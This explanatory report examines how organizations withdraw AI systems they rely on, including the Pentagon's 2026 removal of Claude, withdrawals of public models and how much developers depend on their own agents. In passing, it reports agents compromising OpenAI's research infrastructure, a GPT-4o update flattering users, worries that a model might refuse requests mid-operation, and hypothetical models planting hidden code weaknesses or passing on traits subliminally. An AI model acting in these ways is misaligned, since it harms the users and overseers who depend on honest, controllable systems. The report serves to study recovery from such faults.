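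Restriction is enough when the fault lies in a function that people can take over and they have the time and information to do it better. The task force's finding shows that adding a human decision does not by itself provide that time and information, and a crew with the same misleading display would probably approve the same shot.

Lack of time can make a human check equally ineffective. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10 percent, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report.

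At the hypothetical headquarters, the commander could restrict the model to ranking reports, not discarding them, and have analysts read a random sample from the bottom of the list. Suppose this prevents 6 of the 10 points of monthly harm but takes analysts' time worth 3 points a month. The restriction is then worthwhile if the commander is more than 50 percent sure of the fault. A commander who is 70 percent sure can therefore justify restricting the model, but not withdrawing it without a fallback, which would require 83 percent. The other 4 points of harm would continue each month, so the commander should set a date for deciding whether that is acceptable, because the restriction may otherwise become a way to avoid the decision.

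### Who may order a system stopped

A US commander can normally stop using a tool within one headquarters, but removing a program of record from a whole service requires a decision by senior civilians and a change to the budget plan. The president can order a withdrawal across the government, as President Trump did in February 2026 when he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the order, which followed a dispute over limits on use rather than a failed test.

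Written rules give much less detail about when someone must stop a system. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI that shows unintended behavior, and clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions off. With a few exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and a substantially changed version needs new approval. The deputy defense secretary can waive those reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't oblige any particular official to withdraw a fielded weapon after a bad test result.

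The directive also covers only weapon systems. A language model that proposes targets to human analysts probably falls outside it, unless the Pentagon counts the model as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding or shortened testing. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. Proposed legislation would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with such weapons to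 Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Federal agencies have a clearer duty to stop using faulty AI in their ordinary work. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, imposes this duty for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that inform important decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue such a system if it performs badly, and must stop using it if they can't adequately reduce the risk. They can grant waivers but must disclose them publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

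M-25-21 excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. A benefits office therefore has a clearer duty to stop using a faulty model than a military headquarters that chooses targets. This may change, because the June memorandum also ordered a new policy for AI in those systems and asked the policy's drafters to stay close to M-25-21 where appropriate.

The European Union's AI Act puts the first duty on the supplier. Article 20, *Corrective actions and duty of information*, requires a supplier that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the law to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Article 79 lets national authorities order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system by a deadline. In EU law, "withdrawing" a product means taking it off the market, while "recalling" it also reaches customers who already have it. A recall is therefore closer to what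 withdrawal means for a headquarters.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

| Rule | What it covers | Who can or must stop a system |
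|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Trained operators can switch functions off |
| M-25-21 | High-impact AI at federal agencies, outside national security systems | The agency must stop if it can't reduce the risk |
| AI Act, Article 20 | High-risk civilian AI in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The supplier must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
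| AI Act, Article 79 | Civilian AI in the EU that presents a risk | National authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall |

None of these provisions requires anyone to test a fallback. M-25-21 comes closest because it requires a plan, but an agency could write one that explains how to turn off the software and says little about who would then do the work. The hypothetical headquarters could write such a plan without bringing back any analysts.

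### Protecting people who report faults

Even the best trigger may depend on an analyst noticing something odd. US law forbids reprisals against service members who tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial danger to public safety. But the headquarters analyst received a lower appraisal after finding the fault, and a reviewer might not recognize that as a reprisal.

The commander could arrange for any written fault report to start a test automatically. Staff outside the headquarters would run the test and send the result to both the commander and the analyst. The analyst would then need only a reasonable suspicion to have a test run, and would not have to prove the fault alone.

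Some people will still not report problems, so the headquarters should count how often analysts override the model or redo its work by hand. Kane and Chaudhry observe that operators bypass systems they don't trust. A sudden rise could come from an unreported fault or from new staff who have not learned the system, so the model should be tested before anyone restricts it.

### Whether a supplier should be able to stop a use

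Anthropic wanted to keep the right to refuse the use of Claude for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. The June memorandum goes further, directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it.

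The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and commanders answer to civilian leaders, but neither voters nor commanders choose a company's executives. A supplier that could switch off a system during a battle might get soldiers killed, and an enemy might find a way to switch it off too. Kane and Chaudhry accept that leaving such decisions to companies is problematic. But they think the government's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of proper use. The new policy also rewards suppliers that impose fewer limits, while the Pentagon can't independently check what any of them deliver.

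A supplier often has better evidence of a fault than a single customer, because it can see the same model fail in many places. But it knows much less about the harm that stopping would cause. If the supplier cut off the headquarters' model during a war, the commander would face the gap of 15 points a month that made immediate shutdown unjustifiable whatever the evidence. This is a strong argument against giving the supplier a remote off switch.

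The argument is much weaker against limits that both sides accept in the original contract. A headquarters that has never used a model for a forbidden task has not released staff or changed its plans expecting the model to do it, so it loses little when the supplier enforces the limit. The danger comes from limits that the supplier adds later, or that the two sides interpret differently once the military depends on the system.

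European and American policy now take opposite positions on whether a vendor should be able to disable an AI system it has sold. A company that sold a high-risk hiring system in Europe would eventually have to be ready to disable or recall it. If the same company sold a targeting system to the Pentagon, it would have to be unable to disable that system.

The Pentagon could get much of the benefit of a supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier control. A contract could require the supplier to report any serious fault it finds, in any customer's use of the system, to the military's testers within three days. The testers would check whether the fault affected military work, and a commander would decide what to do. A supplier that objects to a lawful use on moral grounds would not be satisfied by this arrangement and might still refuse to sell. The arrangement would also fail if the test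 office had nobody free to read the warning.

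## Carrying out a withdrawal: the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The Pentagon decided against Claude because of a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, so it didn't need a test result to make the decision. It also had other companies' models available, so removing Claude mostly meant replacing it. The case is still an unusually well-documented example of a large organization removing an AI model that its staff used every day. The removal took 220 days from the first order to the news that use had ended.

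### The first model on classified networks

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's reviews for classified work, according to Scientific American. The vetting for the company's top-secret clearance alone took 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the lawsuits over the removal. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partners' platforms. That July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

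Anthropic's lead then grew. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later ran the removal, called Claude "deeply embedded" in the department. Michael said other AI companies had been less aggressive about placing their own engineers with customers. This looks like the increasing returns Arthur described, since each workflow staff built around Claude made a second supplier seem less necessary.

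Senior officials noticed the Pentagon's dependence on Claude by accident. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine. Michael worried that the model might fail or refuse a request during the next such operation, and he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had no alternative to it. Officials could have learned this a year earlier from a list of the language models approved for classified networks, since Claude was apparently the only one.

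### The order and its deadlines

In mid-February, while the two sides were still negotiating, a senior official said any break would require an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow every lawful use of its models. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to foreign firms, and bar it from military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. This second threat implied that the military needed a product Hegseth was also threatening to ban as too risky.

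After Anthropic refused, the government acted in stages, so news reports date its response anywhere from February 27 to March 6. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump and Hegseth announced the ban online on February 27. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the changeover. The formal determination is dated March 3, and the company received notice on March 4, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The Pentagon made the designation public on March 5. On March 6, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave every unit 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

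The deadline then moved again. The table combines these dates with later ones from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) and from news reports in September and October.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the first order | Step | Deadline at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | August 27 |
| March 6 | 7 | Davies gives units 180 days | September 2 |
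| April 2 | 34 | Davies reissues the memo and restarts the 180 days | September 29 |
| May 21 | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order | September 29 |
| July 9 | 132 | The Air Force's research laboratory formally notifies its contractors | September 29 (September 1 for those contractors) |
| September 10 | 195 | Michael says about 90 percent has moved | September 29 |
| October 5 | 220 | The BBC reports that use has ended | Already passed |

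The Pentagon finished removing Claude 39 days after its first deadline and 6 days after its last. Counting from the first order gives a better estimate of exit time, since moving a deadline doesn't shorten the work. Much of the delay came from paperwork. The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to write an order of less than a page, and by then more than a third of the 220 days had passed.

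The lawsuits did little to stop the removal. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. A federal judge in California blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled it unlawful on August 27. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other on April 8 and upheld it on September 25 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Seventeen former officials later backed a request for the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*), but by then the military had stopped using Claude.

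### What the Pentagon had to undo

Each replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. OpenAI signed a contract within hours of the ban, and in mid-March Michael said the Pentagon had already deployed the company's models, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. But at about the same time, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

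Removing Claude from Maven required more than switching to another model. Two people familiar with the system said in a Reuters story, carried by Air Force Times, that staff had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some of the workflows might run well with another company's model, but the people maintaining them would lose the tool they had used to write them.

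Developers also faced losing the agents they had built to search very large collections of data. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps without further instruction. On classified networks, though, Claude worked more like a chatbot, according to Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who spoke to Scientific American. It sat on top of existing software in a limited number of places and had no connection to weapons. That probably made it easier to remove than an AI system that acts on its own throughout an organization. The next removal may be harder, because a Pentagon task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July 2026, while Claude's removal was still under way.

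Staff's knowledge of Claude's faults was of little use with another model. Kahn feared that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, would be somewhat worse in the first months because people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A headquarters changing models should therefore expect more undetected errors for a while, even if the new model is just as accurate, and should give reviewers extra time.

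Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it. The Air Force's research laboratory asked its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1, but a company may not know that software it bought relies on Claude. Alper (2026) reports in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, pointed out that contractors might also struggle to rule out open-source code from Anthropic. Small companies could move faster. Ten defense start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude within days of the ban, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

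Davies told units to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. This order is sensible if the danger is sabotage. For an ordinary fault, it may be better to start where the fault does more harm than a gap in service would. Claude could then be removed last from a critical system that has no fallback.

Units could apply to Davies for an exemption if they had a plan to reduce the risk and no viable alternative to Claude. These applications would be useful to an auditor because each identifies work that a unit believes it can't do without Claude. An organization could ask for the same applications as an exercise, without ordering a removal.

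### Slow compliance and spreadsheets

Many people who used Claude didn't want to give it up. A contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building new workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

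People had some reason to expect a settlement. According to the California ruling, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract immediately after the ban and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. People comply slowly with an order they expect their superiors to reverse. A commander who suspends a faulty model and promises to bring it back after repairs could meet the same reluctance, since staff will see little point in relearning the old method for a few months.

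Most of the resistance was delay, and open refusal seems to have been rare. One official, who thought the change wasteful, said staff were complying because nobody wanted to "end their career over this". Fear for their careers can keep people from criticizing a system, but in this case it helped get one removed.

The same official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. Only this part of the case resembled a real withdrawal, because the work went back to people and older software. This was possible because staff still knew how to use Excel and had access to the data. Reuters didn't report how many tasks went back to manual work, how much slower they became or how long the arrangement lasted.

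### Forecasts of the exit time

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March Michael was "pretty confident" of replacing Claude within six months. He expected little disruption because staff could use the rival models in much the same way. The actual time was much closer to Michael's forecast, though he missed the first deadline by more than five weeks.

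Saunders may have been describing a bigger job. In Maven, Palantir replaced one component of an already approved platform, and reviewers could have approved that change much faster than a new platform. Pressure from the president and the defense secretary probably sped up the work too. Reviewers may also have given the new models provisional approval and left some checks for later. In that case the Pentagon saved time by accepting risk, and the seven months would be a poor guide for an organization that insists on finishing its reviews before using new models.

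The seven months also run until the Pentagon stopped using Claude, whereas exit time runs until the work is again done adequately, which can happen earlier or later. Maven's users may have reached that point well before October, if the new models worked as well as Michael said. It may have taken longer for a developer who had to rebuild a lost set of agents. Twelve months from the first order would be late February 2027, so Saunders's forecast could still prove right for some systems.

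### Who said what about the transition

People involved gave very different accounts of how the removal went. This section takes the BBC's findings from a Taiwanese news report, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), and the remarks by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, from *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

| Speaker | Account | Interest |
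|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael, September 10 | All Maven work moved "months ago", and users like the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude | He led the talks with Anthropic and wrote the memo justifying its designation |
| Shyam Sankar, October 11 | The Pentagon has replaced Claude with no operational impact | Palantir builds Maven and sells customers the ability to switch models |
| Several of the BBC's sources | The military still used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran | Unknown, since they are anonymous |
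| A former defense official, to the BBC | Models are not "plug and play", and removing one after integration is painful | No longer responsible for the result |
| Staff and contractors, to Reuters | Claude is better than the alternatives, and removing it is wasteful | Many had built their own work around it |

Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if Maven stopped using Claude before other classified systems did. Stanley's forecast implies that Maven's work on Iran did not begin to move before mid-April, and Michael's phrase "months ago", used in September, suggests that the move had finished by about July. Maven would then have changed models within roughly four and a half months of the order, while the other systems kept using Claude until October. But the BBC's sources described Claude sorting satellite and drone images to help identify targets, which sounds like Maven. If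 they meant Maven, either Michael was wrong or some of Maven's workflows still relied on Claude after the main change.

Usage records would show whether a withdrawal is complete. Whoever orders one should define its end as the first full week in which no network sends the system a request, and have someone outside the program check the records. Without such a definition, Michael's 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. It could refer to systems, users or requests, and the remaining 10 percent could include the work that was hardest to move.

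Sankar's claim that operations did not suffer is plausible, but the replacement models may never have been tested as Claude was. The war had begun by March 7, so the 38-day air campaign was over by mid-April, when the move away from Claude had barely started. In an interview published in late October, Sankar said that Palantir still works with Anthropic and has worked hard to let customers change models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). That gives him a reason to describe switching as easy, but little reason to disparage Claude.

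In September, an official told Vincent that work taking 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official was comparing a private subscription with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and blamed restrictions such as the lack of access to email. The twelvefold difference therefore doesn't measure what the Pentagon lost by removing Claude.

### What the removal shows about lock-in

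The case weakens the strongest predictions of lock-in. The Pentagon gave up a tool that many of its users considered the best available, during a war and against the wishes of its own technical staff. Liebowitz and Margolis, critics of lock-in theory, would expect this from an organization whose leaders can coordinate everyone by order. It is also evidence against the idea that informal resistance usually defeats such orders, although resistance did slow this one.

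Other predictions were more accurate. Replacing the model itself was quick, and most of the effort went into approvals, workflows and habits, the kinds of adjustment that Sydow and colleagues say make a path hard to leave. The people who had built the most with Claude stood to lose the most from its removal. The Pentagon also could not leave quickly until it had brought in other suppliers, because it had only one for classified work.

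Conditions were unusually favorable for a withdrawal. The president and the defense secretary both wanted Claude gone, and several rivals wanted the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the move if the Pentagon chose another supplier. The military had used Claude Gov for less than a year when the order came. Maven was not yet a program of record, and few officers can have built a career on Claude in that time. Collingridge's dilemma implies that such an early withdrawal should have been relatively easy, yet it took more than seven months.

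That delay would have mattered far more if Claude had been dangerous. The Pentagon's stated reason for the ban was a contract term, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. But Davies's March memo called Claude an "unacceptable supply chain risk", and the military kept using it in a war. Either senior officials did not believe the warning, as the California judge concluded, or they believed it and could not stop any sooner. A fault like the one at the hypothetical headquarters, which does 10 points of harm a month, would have done 70 points of harm during a seven-month exit.

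### Several suppliers and a shared fault

The Pentagon's main remedy was to sign up more suppliers. By October, according to Sankar, it was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. This should make the next substitution faster, because several models will already have approval. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports that Rand Waldron, an executive at Oracle, which sells cloud computing to the government, expects different models to specialize in tasks such as programming, logistics and targeting. The department would then have several suppliers, but each workflow might still depend on one. A unit can test for this dependence by running its most important workflow on its second-choice model.

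Michael has also suggested that the leading models may become more alike as they learn from similar uses, which would make it easier to replace one with another. This similarity could also make them more likely to share faults.

If testers found that every language model on the Pentagon's networks discarded contradictory reports, ending the models' use might take less than seven months, since nobody would have to approve a replacement. Getting their work done again would probably take much longer, because people would have to do it. The withdrawal would also be harder politically, because every supplier would have a reason to dispute the finding, whereas Anthropic's rivals gained from its removal in 2026.

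The 2026 removal provides almost no evidence about how the military would cope with that. The number of Maven users doubled between January and September, so the Pentagon was probably growing more dependent on language models in general while it ended its dependence on Claude. The best evidence would come from the staff who went back to Excel. The Pentagon could ask them which tasks they kept doing, how much longer each one took and which they dropped.

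## Withdrawing models that the public and their own developers rely on

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using one model. When a company withdraws a public model, all its users can lose access within hours, even if they have no replacement. AI developers face both problems because they offer models to the public and also use them to write their own code and run experiments.

### Four withdrawals of public models

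OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. The company noticed within days and restored the earlier version in about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the update did well in tests before release, and users in a trial liked it. A few expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. User satisfaction is a poor measure of sycophancy, since people often enjoy flattery.

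On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying users, and within a week they had it back. Altman later called the sudden removal a mistake.

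OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, but by then only paying users could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users.

The US government ordered the fourth withdrawal. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and the models returned on July 1.

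| Withdrawal | Who decided | How fast it took effect | What users did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | About a day | Went back to the earlier version |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Immediately | Protested, and paying users got it back |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks' notice | Some protested, without success |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Immediately | Waited 19 days or used other models |

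None of these was strictly a withdrawal, because none permanently returned the models' work to people. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) calls the June order a recall, but it turned out to be a suspension. The order's effects were also limited because comparable models remained available elsewhere.

All four took effect quickly because the developer ran the model on its own computers and could change or remove it for everyone at once. Users' exit time could be much longer. Someone who had spent months refining instructions for GPT-4o still had to adapt them to GPT-5, and that work didn't affect OpenAI until people complained. The April update was easy to reverse partly because few people had adjusted to it in the few days since its release.

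### Orders that nobody can plan for

A government can now take away a public model without warning, and developers don't know what would lead it to do so. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the legal expert Egan (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented use of export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system arbitrary, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

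In early August the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to the text (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Secrecy may sometimes be justified, since a published list of dangerous abilities could help people misuse them. But users can't estimate the chance of another shutdown if they don't know what would trigger one. An organization that relies on a public model should therefore plan for losing it on any day, and find out beforehand which work could wait 19 days.

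### Why nobody can recall released weights

Developers can withdraw a model only while they control every copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a sufficiently powerful computer. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

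The developer can delete its own copy, end the license and ask websites to remove theirs. This stops some new downloads but doesn't affect the copies already on private computers, which run without contacting the developer. Suppose 10,000 organizations have downloaded a model and 99 percent of them delete it when the developer announces a fault. A hundred organizations still have it, and any of them could publish it again under another name. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

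Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. For example, large models need expensive computers, so a government could restrict the companies that rent out those computers.

Open weights can make leaving easier for a single organization. The hypothetical headquarters could delete its copy whenever it liked, and no supplier could take the model away in the middle of a war. The headquarters would control its own use of the model, because the developer gave up control over other users when it released the weights.

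### How much developers use their own models

AI developers have reorganized their own work around AI faster than most of their customers have. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's tool for delegating tasks to AI agents. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. Several OpenAI employees co-wrote the study. The amount of text a model produces also doesn't show how much of it was useful.

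OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes figures from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, and a measurement from Anthropic.

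| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Researchers changed which tasks they delegated |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 human hours on which agents succeeded | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | Same |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Claude supplied some of the ratings |

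At Anthropic, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still make many of the important decisions. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a tiny share of its agents' output, and that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, researchers still complained about the agents' judgment.

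METR, which evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It estimated that scores on well-specified tasks were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

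### What a developer would lose without AI

METR's estimates give a rough idea of how much Anthropic would slow down if it stopped using AI in its research. If the company is improving its models twice as fast as before, and 80 percent of the gain comes from AI, then without AI it would work at 1.2 times the old pace, or 60 percent of its present pace. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, which would put the company at 82 or 47 percent of its present pace without AI.

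In a survey at OpenAI, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If that means six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, a team of ten that lost its agents would also keep about 60 percent of its pace.

The hypothetical headquarters would keep only 4 percent. On these figures, AI developers are much less dependent on agents than their heavy use suggests, and could probably withdraw the agents if they accepted slower research. But the calculations assume that staff can still work as they did before, which nobody has tested.

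If OpenAI withdrew its AI agents, its researchers would again need people to help them with failed experiments. There are signs that this fallback is already weakening. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get such help. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team ended its sessions. This freed engineers for other work, but fewer people now regularly practice finding out why experiments fail.

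### A pause inside OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in July 2026 partly tested whether a developer can withdraw systems it relies on. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7 it put further restrictions on one model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

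In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI used for Astra-class models in this kind of training fell 59.2 percent. Use by other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell about 2 percent.

A developer can therefore restrict one of its models quickly without leaving much equipment idle. This is good evidence for substitution, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could work without AI, since its researchers were using agents more than ever in mid-August. OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by new safety controls will be used for other work, so a pause on one model may not slow AI development as a whole.

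### What remains after a model is switched off

Switching off a model doesn't remove the code it wrote, the data it generated or the later models that learned from that data. If the headquarters withdrew its model, it would still have to check two years of target lists. A developer would have a harder job because its model's output becomes part of the tools and models it uses next.

Code can carry a hidden fault into later software. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns readable code into a form computers can run. This one added a secret way in to another program and copied the trick into any new version of itself. Someone could then delete the trick from the compiler's readable code, so that nobody reading it would find anything wrong, and still get a corrupted compiler.

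Training data can also carry traits from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for a certain animal and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists acquired the same preference, even though the lists never mentioned the animal. The effect appeared when both models came from the same starting model, as is often the case within one company. Removing suspicious text from the data may therefore not be enough to keep a trait from passing to the next model.

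Kasneci and Kasneci discuss a slower problem called model collapse. When new models learn mainly from the output of older ones, rare cases can disappear from the data, and the models become more alike. They add that the severity depends on how carefully developers choose their data and whether developers still have fresh material from people. A developer that stores such material can fall back on it.

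### Rechecking an untrustworthy model's work

Suppose a developer learns that a model it has used for a year sometimes plants hidden weaknesses in software. The model wrote 6 million lines of code that are still in use. The developer can switch the model off in minutes, but then has to decide which code to recheck and in what order.

1. Activity records and access controls come first, because investigators need to know what the model did. The developer should also replace every password and key that the model could have read.
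2. Next are compilers and similar tools, since a fault there could corrupt software that people have already checked.
3. Safety tests and monitors follow. If the model wrote or graded tests that later models passed, the developer has to repeat them.
4. Training data and later models come next, beginning with any model that the public is using.
5. The rest of the code and the research findings come last. Researchers may have abandoned a good idea because the model reported a failed experiment.

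If an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour, all 6 million lines would take 30,000 hours. A hundred engineers reviewing for 30 hours a week would need ten weeks. If the first three groups contain 600,000 lines, they would take one week, so the order of review matters. Engineers would still miss some well-hidden weaknesses, so it may be safer to rewrite the most important programs from scratch. Other AI models could speed up the review, but separately built models often make similar mistakes, and a model descended from the faulty one would be an especially poor choice.

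The later models might take longest to replace. Suppose the developer has trained four generations since the faulty model, each partly on its predecessor's output, and each took three months. Rebuilding them one after another from the last model it trusts would take a year. If it has enough clean data and has recorded where every piece of data came from, it could instead train a single replacement in three months. Good records would therefore save nine months, but the developer would need to have kept them since before anyone suspected a fault.

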